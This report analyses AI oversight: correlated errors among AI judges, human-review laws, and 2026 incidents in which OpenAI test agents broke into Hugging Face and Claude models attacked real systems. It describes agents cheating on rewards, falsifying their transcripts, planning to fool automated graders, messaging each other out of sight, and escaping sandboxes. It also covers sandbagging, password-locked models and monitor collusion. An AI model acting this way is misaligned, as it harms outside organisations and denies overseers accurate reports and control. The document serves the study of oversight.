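### Second checks that share the first one's errors

If a company adds a second AI reviewer, errors that both reviewers share can outweigh an improvement in their ability. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 of every 100 flawed outputs. If their misses are unrelated, one flawed output gets past both on average. Two better reviewers that each miss the same 5 would let all 5 through.

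To see how far AI models share errors, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses a measure that allows for agreement by chance. Its basic form is:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a simple version of the measure, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 80% of the time would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. If two models with that accuracy agree on 84%, they are 16 percentage points above chance out of a possible 32, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the models' confidence and which wrong answers they choose.

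The researchers had nine AI judges mark other models' answers to exam-style questions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B, 51% to 41%. All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. With that control, the correlation between similarity and marks was between 0.35 and 0.65. It was generally weaker for larger judges but did not disappear.

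More capable models also tended to make mistakes that were more alike. A company that upgrades both the system and its reviewer may therefore lose some of the benefit of having a reviewer.

Mixing different models can help. When Carro and colleagues had seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss their verdicts, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. In panels of seven that drew on five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues also told the models in the mixed panels to play people from different backgrounds, so the choice of models may not explain the whole improvement.

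### Rules that require a human reviewer

Many governments respond to the risks of algorithms by requiring a person to review the results. In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials make the final decision, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argued that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them. In the studies he reviewed, people often followed bad advice from an algorithm and overruled good advice. He thought the policies could do harm, because the presence of a reviewer makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and shifts the blame to front-line staff. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would review both the justification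 and the evidence before the agency could go ahead.

Green's argument for changing the institution is persuasive, because replacing an official is unlikely to help if reviewers fail in many settings. But the evidence shows only that common forms of review work badly, and other forms may work. Khan's judges did much better when a second system challenged the first.

The European Union's AI Act makes demands of both systems and people. Under Article 14, providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

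- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

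These rules cover the overseer's abilities, information and powers more fully than many of the policies Green criticised, but they cover incentives and workload in much less detail. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and managers may still complain whenever a reviewer presses the stop button.

Nobody can judge the results yet, because the obligations for high-risk systems have not started to apply. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

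Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, starts from the possibility that overseers are incompetent or have bad incentives. He argues that democracies use elections, courts and divided powers to limit the damage untrustworthy politicians can do, rather than relying on finding trustworthy ones. He would apply the same "institutionalised distrust" to AI oversight by requiring overseers to justify their decisions, serve limited terms, share decisions with others and be legally accountable for them.

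Laux's proposals address structure directly, but he derives them from democratic theory and does not test them.

### Rare errors, accountability and workload

Experiments from medicine and psychology are more informative about working conditions. In 2013 Karla Evans and colleagues reported adding 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Cancer remained rare among the images the radiologists read, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a session where half the images showed cancer, and they missed 12%.

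The radiologists probably also paid more attention in a special session, which could explain part of the gap. But Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found a similar effect in the laboratory in 2005. Volunteers looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Later experiments suggest that rarity mainly makes people require stronger evidence before they report an object.

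Serious errors by an AI system may be much rarer than one in a hundred, so a company that tests its reviewers on a batch in which half the outputs are flawed will probably overestimate the share of errors they catch in normal work. It could get a better estimate, and perhaps keep reviewers more alert, by hiding known errors among ordinary outputs. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

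Accountability can also change how reviewers behave. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that students in a flight simulation relied less blindly on an automated aid when they were held accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. The benefit depends on what people are accountable for, because overseers who must file a report only when they override a system, as in the earlier example, have a reason to leave its errors uncorrected.

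Workload also matters. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993 that people who monitored a consistently reliable automated system while doing two other tasks overlooked many of its failures. This problem disappeared when monitoring was the only task. The participants were comparable, so the extra tasks were probably the cause. But the experiments lasted hours at most, so they cannot rule out that people may become careless over months.

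### Whether the better arrangement stays better

An arrangement that works best with today's AI systems may not work best with stronger ones. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors under one set of rules and 75% under another. With a more capable system, they might catch only 50% under the first set and 70% under the second. A company that compared the rules only with the weaker system would choose the first set, even though the second works better with the stronger system.

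In a limited test, Khan and colleagues made the AI systems more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the one that another model rated most convincing. This raised judges' accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy, which widened debate's advantage. Accuracy in debate fell when the researchers removed the verified quotations, because a debater with the wrong answer could more easily make things up. Kenton and colleagues used a wider set of tasks in 2024 and found that stronger debaters improved accuracy only slightly.

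None of these systems was trying to escape control, and most had received training that encouraged honesty. A system with a strong incentive to deceive might find weaknesses in a debate that these systems never looked for. The judges and debaters were also much closer in ability than people and AI systems may one day be.

Developers can at least repeat the comparison as systems improve. In the 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that how quickly a judge became less reliable might matter more than how reliable it was at the start. A weakened judge supported nearly the same accuracy as a better one when the reliability of both declined at a similarly slow rate. A company choosing between two forms of review should therefore measure how quickly each gets worse under training, as well as which one catches more errors at the start.

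## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about causes

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems months earlier. These cases involve real overseers under real working conditions, which most experiments lack. But nobody varied the conditions one at a time, so investigators have to infer the causes from what went wrong.

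### How investigators assign causes

James Reason, who recommended the substitution test as a guide to blame, described two approaches to error in a 2000 article. Investigators who take the person approach look for the cause in the people closest to the accident, such as a careless nurse or a pilot who forgot a step, and the usual remedies are retraining, warnings and discipline. Those who take the system approach assume that people make mistakes in every organisation and ask why the defences did not stop this one. Reason compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes must line up for an accident to happen. Some holes are mistakes made on the day of the accident, while others, which he called latent conditions, may come from decisions that designers or managers made years before.

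Every organisation has latent conditions, so an investigator who looks for them will always find some. A latent condition helps to explain an accident only if the accident would have been less likely without it.

Knowing the outcome also distorts an investigator's judgement. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and told different groups different endings. People showed hindsight bias, tending to think the ending they had read had been likely all along, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The severity of the outcome also affects judgement. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked anaesthetists to review cases that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share who called the care appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

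A security alert looks like an obvious warning to anyone who knows that a break-in followed. To judge the person who dismissed it, an investigator needs to know how many similar alerts were false alarms. If 2 alerts in 100 come from a real escape, someone who always lets the test continue is right 98 times. That may still be a bad policy if an escape does enough damage, but the fault then lies in the person's threshold for raising an alarm, which the employer may have set.

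### How OpenAI's overseers responded

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether an AI system can turn a software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The agents could install software from an internal store, and from May they also used it to leave messages for one another, which OpenAI had not intended. The table is based on the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

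| Date | What the agents did | What the overseers did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | Around this time, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and found the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Had overloaded the store, which failed late on 4 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, shut the store down and blocked the routes they knew of |
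| 7 July | Returned to work on cyber evaluations | OpenAI had allowed the evaluations to resume |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the break-in |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in; OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, stop the test and link its agents to the break-in |

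OpenAI told the public on 21 July. It had taken nine days from the first intrusion, and 55 days from the first sign of forbidden internet access, to realise that it was responsible. Hugging Face had noticed the attack first. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights the moment when OpenAI realised this. Its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

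Journalists focused on the missed chances. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed several warnings or failed to act on them, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages between agents happened to coincide, but it concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

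The substitution test gives different results for different decisions. On 27 June, the on-call staff knew that agents were using the store to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. But a test of hacking ability produces activity that looks like hacking, so another security responder might well have let it continue. A specialist in AI misbehaviour would probably have worried more about agents communicating without permission. OpenAI had such specialists, which makes this look like a failure of competence. However, the company says it is only now specifying which teams must join the response to such incidents and who has the right to stop the activity. If the on-call list contained only security staff, replacing one with another would have changed little.

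On 5 July, the responders acted within hours. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although responders had found it eight days earlier. This failure was structural, because new leaders would have been just as uninformed.

The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to excuse. By then OpenAI knew that agents had taken administrator control of a system meant only to supply them with software. It had blocked the known routes, but agents able to find one unknown weakness could plausibly find another, and they were back on the internet early the next day. A more cautious manager could have waited longer before resuming, so the decision looks like poor judgement unless the testing schedule forced it.

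OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training and evaluations. It says the new monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but earlier alerts had reached people who let the tests go on or restarted them. A new rule for the most severe alerts may therefore matter more. Staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Because they need less evidence to stop a test, they will also stop more harmless ones.

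### What training had rewarded

Oversight had also failed before the tests began. OpenAI reviewed old training records and found that it had rewarded agents for getting results in unintended ways. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Over the training runs behind the incident, agents increasingly cheated in this way and probed the surrounding computer systems.

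Some tasks gave the agents little alternative to cheating. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI thinks some of them may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Whoever chose or checked the tasks could have reduced the pressure to cheat by removing the impossible ones, although it is often hard to prove that a software weakness cannot be exploited.

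*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Two of the three outside investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check. OpenAI says instead that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have removed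 the reason for the attack. Expecting an inspection also did not make the agents honest, and it led many of them to look for ways to make cheating appear legitimate.

The agents also tried to alter their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true if the monitors use a separate record. Otherwise, the overseers had less reliable information than OpenAI suggests.

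### Anthropic's delayed discovery

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began a review of 141,006 test runs to look for similar cases, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Within a day, the reviewers had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic informed the testing company Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. It managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

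In each case, a Claude model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but Irregular's test environment was connected. The models attacked real systems, and one published a malicious software package that ran on 15 computers.

In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic explained in a later assessment that its first search had missed a set of transcripts. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million. Reading those at one minute each would take a person working 2,000 hours a year about 77 years. Claude reviewed them instead and found no further incidents as serious as the four. This solved the workload problem, but a reviewer that resembles the system under review may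 share its errors.

That the first three incidents came to light within a day suggests that Anthropic had the records and the skill to find them, and that nobody had been looking. Before July, the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Six of the 141,006 runs were involved in the first three incidents, or about one in 23,500. If a company picks 1% of such runs at random and reads them perfectly, its chance of seeing any of the six is:

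1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%

A company would have to read about a third of all the runs, chosen at random, to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one of the six. It could improve the odds by choosing unusual runs instead. But a better reader given a small random sample would almost certainly have missed all six, so by the substitution test this part of the failure was structural.

The open internet connection is different, because an engineer who tested it before the evaluations began would probably have found the problem in minutes. Anthropic agrees that careful checks by either company could have prevented the incidents. If someone was responsible for checking, that person failed. But if each company thought the other had checked, nobody was responsible, and a more careful engineer at either company might not have checked either. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with its partner, which suggests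 the second explanation, though it may have chosen that word to be tactful. Fortune (2026) attributes the misconfiguration to Irregular.

### A diagnosis that changed

On 30 July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which would be a fault in what the models were disposed to do. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to both operational security and the models' behaviour. In its later assessment, Anthropic withdrew its claim about what the models believed and concluded that they had explained away evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

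The company reached this conclusion partly by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts with some of the evidence changed. Claude Mythos 5, which had published the malicious package, generally continued its attack when there was stronger evidence that its target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was real, attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

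Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Monitors that can block an action as it happens caught such behaviour reliably. But a type that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

In another test, copies of the same model, Mythos 5, read the results of individual actions from the incident without anything that had come before. They were much more likely than the original to recognise that the system was real. The original could interpret the evidence, but its judgement was worse in the middle of the task. A monitor might therefore do better if it first looked at results without the agent's commentary.

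Faulty training may have contributed to the July incidents. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments that rewarded cheating or could have done so. In simulations, this model tried to escape its test environment and attack other systems, while the company's released models misbehaved less severely. The experiment shows that such training can cause reckless behaviour, but not that it caused the July incidents, because the researchers had deliberately concentrated the faulty environments. Anthropic looked for the origin of the models' biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

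### How many failures there were

The four incidents at Anthropic and the one at OpenAI may not be five independent failures of oversight, because Irregular built all four of the environments in which Claude got out. If the same misunderstanding left all four environments open to the internet, the Anthropic incidents are closer to one failure that nobody noticed for months. They give little reason to think that any other company's staff would have made the same mistake.

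The monitoring failures are better evidence of a common design. OpenAI and Anthropic have different staff and built their systems separately, yet both had put most of their monitoring effort into the AI agents that write code for their own employees. They left large parts of testing with less supervision, even though they switched off safeguards there. An evaluation may have seemed safe because its targets were fictional.

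In April, before the incidents came to light, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort, temporarily moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Most teams had met their goals by early summer, but Anthropic admits that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Adding engineers could not catch the incidents because few of them were looking at evaluations.

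A third organisation had an incident that involved no misconfiguration. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Sealing the environments at Irregular would have prevented the four incidents there, but it would not have made the model safe to test online.

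Another possible explanation for the similar gaps is that AI companies recruit from the same small group of people, who may share the belief that tests are low-risk. In that case, the common cause would be a gap in their knowledge, which security engineers from another industry might have noticed. The evidence so far fits both explanations. People at these companies have since learned from the incidents that tests can be risky, so a similar gap in 2027 would be much harder to blame on ignorance.

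Workload had a clearer effect on training. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than its staff could check them. It stopped all changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. But human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings from the automated monitors as not serious enough, which let faulty environments stay in training for longer. In a similar case at OpenAI on 27 June, on-call staff decided that an automated alarm was not serious enough.

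### An assumption about human oversight at DeepMind

Google DeepMind had published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm inside the company only if it understood its situation and could act as stealthily as the most skilled people. Its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not. DeepMind assumed that ordinary oversight prevents all but exceptionally skilled employees from doing severe harm.

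Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, challenged that assumption. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case, with little contact with DeepMind. They found only a short paragraph supporting the claim about employees, and no adequate description of the oversight. They also thought the comparison with employees was weak, because AI systems work faster, many copies can make the same mistake at once, and they may produce more than people can review.

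The reviewers offered two counterexamples in which one change got past the ordinary controls without stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over 460 million dollars.

CrowdStrike is the stronger example, because Knight Capital's loss was below the billion dollars that the reviewers set as the threshold for severe financial harm. Both cases were accidents, and a company may watch less closely for honest mistakes than for sabotage. Still, if an accident got through, a saboteur with the same access might not have needed to hide what they were doing.

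The incidents of July partly support the reviewers. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the automated graders, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The agents wrote openly about their plans, yet still avoided detection for days or months. The damage was far below a billion dollars, so the incidents do not refute DeepMind's claim about severe harm, but they make it unwise to assume that agents need great stealth to get past ordinary oversight.

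### What the remedies change

The companies' remedies can be sorted by whether they change the overseers, the structure of oversight or the agents.

| Remedy | Company | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Temporarily moving about 150 engineers to security and related work, from April | Anthropic | The number of overseers |
| Monitoring more of training and testing | Both | What the overseers can see |
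| Checking before each test that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved | Anthropic and its partners | Who is responsible for what |
| Pausing unless staff can show that a severe alert is false | OpenAI | The criterion and the authority to stop |
| Stricter conditions for dismissing a warning about a training environment | Anthropic | The criterion |
| Stronger isolation, with several independent barriers | Both | How much depends on any one overseer |
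| Training against cheating and reckless behaviour | Both | The agents |
| Placing outside evaluators inside the company | Anthropic | The overseers' independence |

Only the first remedy mainly adds people, and it began before the incidents came to light. Most of the others would stay in place if every reviewer left. The companies therefore seem to think their oversight was badly designed, but their published plans are weak evidence of that, because a company is unlikely to announce that its employees were incompetent. Anthropic explicitly follows the practice of blameless postmortems, in which investigators avoid blaming individuals so that people will speak openly about what happened. This also makes failures of competence less likely to appear in the published account.

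Improving the agents can make the overseers look better than they are. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. If an overseer catches half of these actions, it misses about 40 in every 100 runs with the old model and 15 with the newer ones, so incidents fall by more than half even though the oversight hasn't improved.

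### Who can check the companies' accounts

Most of what is publicly known about these overseers comes from their employers. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, but their agreement did not cover the company's own investigation or its remedies. Their report therefore helps to explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face but contains little about why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators write that they knew harsh criticism might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions. But replacing METR with another evaluator would not remove this pressure, because any organisation that needs a company's permission to investigate will face it.

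METR's later work shows how much depends on the terms of a review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only Anthropic's own report as evidence. The company could veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The work took 11 weeks and included interviews with employees, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was free to disclose the removal.

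ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check but argues that publishing the details would help others speed up too. His concern is reasonable, but the removals leave readers relying on METR's judgement instead of the evidence.

METR's investigation of the Claude incidents is separate and has broader terms. It has an initial period of eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information. The investigation could show whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular was responsible for checking the internet connection. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's remedies would address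 the causes. METR expects that work to take weeks or months.

Even a thorough investigation of every known incident would give a biased picture, because successful oversight rarely leads to a public report. Some successes appear in accounts of failures. The Python Package Index, the public registry where Mythos 5 published its malicious package, removed it automatically after about an hour. Anthropic also found other badly configured test environments that its models had made use of without compromising anything outside them. Without a count of such cases, nobody can work out what share of dangerous behaviour overseers catch. Anthropic had not found any of its own incidents until 23 July, and a company that reports none may have excellent oversight or may never have searched its records.

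## Which lessons of planned economies carry over to AI oversight

Each failure of Soviet planning had its own causes, such as targets that covered only part of the work, or managers who expected to work under next year's plan too. A lesson carries over to AI oversight only where the same causes are present, so each mechanism has to be compared separately.

### Success indicators and training rewards

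Soviet factories made heavy nails because planners could measure only part of what they wanted and managers' rewards depended on the measured part. Both conditions hold in AI training. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

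Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a training reward to an employment contract. No contract covers every situation, because people cannot foresee everything, extra clauses cost money to write and enforce, and courts cannot verify some of what matters. Rewards fall short for similar reasons, and they call this shortfall "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

However, a Soviet manager wanted his bonus before anyone set him a target, whereas an AI system gets its aims from training. LaCroix (2026) infers in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that people and AI systems have no inherent conflict, and that conflict arises only because nobody can specify an objective completely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield agree that the two share a goal in principle. But they argue that once a system has been trained on a flawed reward, the system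 and its designers may work against each other like any other agent and principal.

Training also changes the agent more deeply than a target changes a manager. A director who made useless nails to meet a target still knew what a good nail was and could make one when the target changed. A bad reward can leave an AI system with a tendency to cheat on other tasks too, as Anthropic found when it trained a model on 80 faulty environments. But a developer can go back to a copy of the system saved before it learned to cheat, which Soviet planners could not do with managers.

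### Hidden capacity

The ratchet effect requires an agent that knows what it can do, expects a good result to raise later demands, and minds if they rise. An AI model taking a test doesn't automatically meet the last condition. It earns no bonus next year, and a newer model may have replaced it by then. It is more like a manager who expects to leave soon and so, in Weitzman's model, has good reason to work hard.

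Models can still underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, let models read a document saying that developers would remove some of the models' abilities if they scored high in arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored much lower than it otherwise did. The test shows that a model can hold back its performance, as Soviet managers did, when it has a similar reason. Because the researchers supplied that reason, the test does not show how often models do this in practice.

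The developer may fit the factory manager's role better than the model does. Safety policies often require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. A high test score therefore creates work for the company, much as a good year raised a factory's target. This gives the company a motive to test less thoroughly, though it doesn't show that any company has done so.

Testers also have tools that planners lacked. They can give the same task to two groups of 1,000 copies of a model, with only the first group led to believe that its score matters. If 62% of the first group succeed and 70% of the second, the gap is nearly four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. A planner could not make this comparison with one factory and one result a year. Testers can also retrain a model to bring out an ability it hides. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues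 built models that hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that training on a few good examples was often enough to restore it.

Neither tool is certain to work. A model that treats both conditions as possible tests may underperform in both, so that the gap disappears. Good examples are also hard to find for tasks that no person can do.

### Knowledge that overseers lack

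Much of what an AI overseer needs to know is in one place, since the developer can record everything a system does, whereas the knowledge Hayek's planner lacked was scattered. The difficulty is reading and understanding the records. Anthropic had the transcripts of its models' break-ins for months before anyone looked for them. Better technology could help with this, as on the first reading of Hayek.

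Some of what an AI system has learned may never appear in a transcript. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, points out that a system may act on statistical patterns that have no short description in words. A good factory manager might have had the same trouble explaining a decision, but nobody could examine his brain to find the reasons. Interpretability researchers can partly examine the inner workings of an AI system, but in 2025 Shah and colleagues judged their field too immature to test whether a model's explanation reflects its actual reasoning.

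Knowledge about the effects of AI is scattered in the way Hayek described. LaCroix gives the example of software that uses past arrest records to predict where crime will occur. Arrests depend partly on where the police have been, so the software sends more officers to neighbourhoods that already had many, and their new arrests seem to confirm the prediction. Residents may see this happening but have little power to correct it. A more skilled reviewer at the software company would still lack the residents' knowledge. A market might not pass it on either, because the police department, not the residents, buys the software.

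Giving an overseer more information can also do harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in which a subordinate puts less effort into learning about a decision if the boss knows enough to overrule him. The boss may then do better by staying ignorant. This suggests that an AI system's behaviour may also depend on what it expects its overseer to know. Many of OpenAI's agents, for instance, tried to disguise their cheating because they expected a scorer to read their transcripts.

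Whether AI could plan an economy is a separate question from whether it can be supervised. In planning, AI would assist the planner instead of being the agent under supervision, and even an excellent AI planner could be impossible to supervise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case against central planning by turning local know-how into data that a head office can own, and by helping the head office process far more of it. Once knowledge can move in this way, their model favours central ownership whenever λ > 1 + 3α, where λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the return on a manager's effort and α is the share of that return the manager could get alone. If α is 0.2, central ownership is certain to be better in the model when coordination raises the return by more than 60%. The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing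 in Project Syndicate in 2023, considers "AI socialism" only a superficial answer to Hayek, who cared about how people create knowledge as they adapt to change. He adds that concentrated power is dangerous even when the planner is well informed, since Stalin knew enough to take Ukraine's grain during the famine of the early 1930s.

### Promises to stop

A developer can face the same temptation that gives a planner a soft budget constraint. Suppose a company has spent $1 billion training a model and then finds that its safeguards don't work. If releasing the model anyway would bring the company $1.4 billion in revenue and $0.5 billion in expected losses, it gains $0.9 billion by releasing, although the project as a whole loses $0.1 billion. Staff who foresee this have less reason to get the safeguards ready before training starts.

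One remedy is to promise in advance to stop, as Anthropic did in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his crew bind him so that he could not follow the sirens' song, a story economists often use to explain commitment.

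Anthropic's reasons do not match the Soviet case well. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* also quotes the policy's warning that if careful developers paused alone, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace". This argument about rivals would apply even if Anthropic had not yet spent anything on its next model.

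The two problems therefore need opposite remedies. Dewatripont and Maskin showed that dividing funding among several lenders can harden a soft budget constraint, but dividing AI development among several companies makes a promise to pause harder to keep, because any company that pauses falls behind. A rule binding every developer would help, and Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow development without regulators. A state monopoly on AI would also avoid the race, but it would have the planner's original problem.

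Events later in 2026 count against the stronger claim that developers cannot stop. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, following the July break-in. It also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cited a report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Shelving a model after paying to develop it is the opposite of what a planner with a soft budget constraint is expected to do. Anthropic, which had months earlier withdrawn its promise to pause, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

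These pauses are weaker evidence that companies would stop when they have a lot to lose by stopping. After a public break-in, carrying on might have hurt OpenAI more than a short delay, and if so, it would have paused without having promised to. A promise matters when a company would gain by breaking it, for instance during a year-long pause while its rivals keep working. No developer has yet been in that position. A policy is also a weak restraint if the company can rewrite it whenever it likes. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and 8 July, though some of those revisions may well have been improvements.

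### Overseers that are copies, and agents that are cleverer

AI systems can oversee other AI systems, which changes the principal-agent problem. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that copies of one system would have the same values and could therefore get honest information from one another by asking. If so, a company staffed by copies would avoid much of the concealment found in Soviet ministries. Rohin Shah replied that large organisations also struggle because their plans are too complicated to communicate, and that AI services built for different tasks might still have conflicting aims.

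Shared values help oversight only if the values are good. A monitor with the same fault as the system it watches might choose not to report the fault. Shah and colleagues call this collusion and say that any safety argument that relies on AI monitors has to withstand it. Khrushchev could at least make regional leaders compete for promotion, which would have been pointless if they had all wanted the same outcome.

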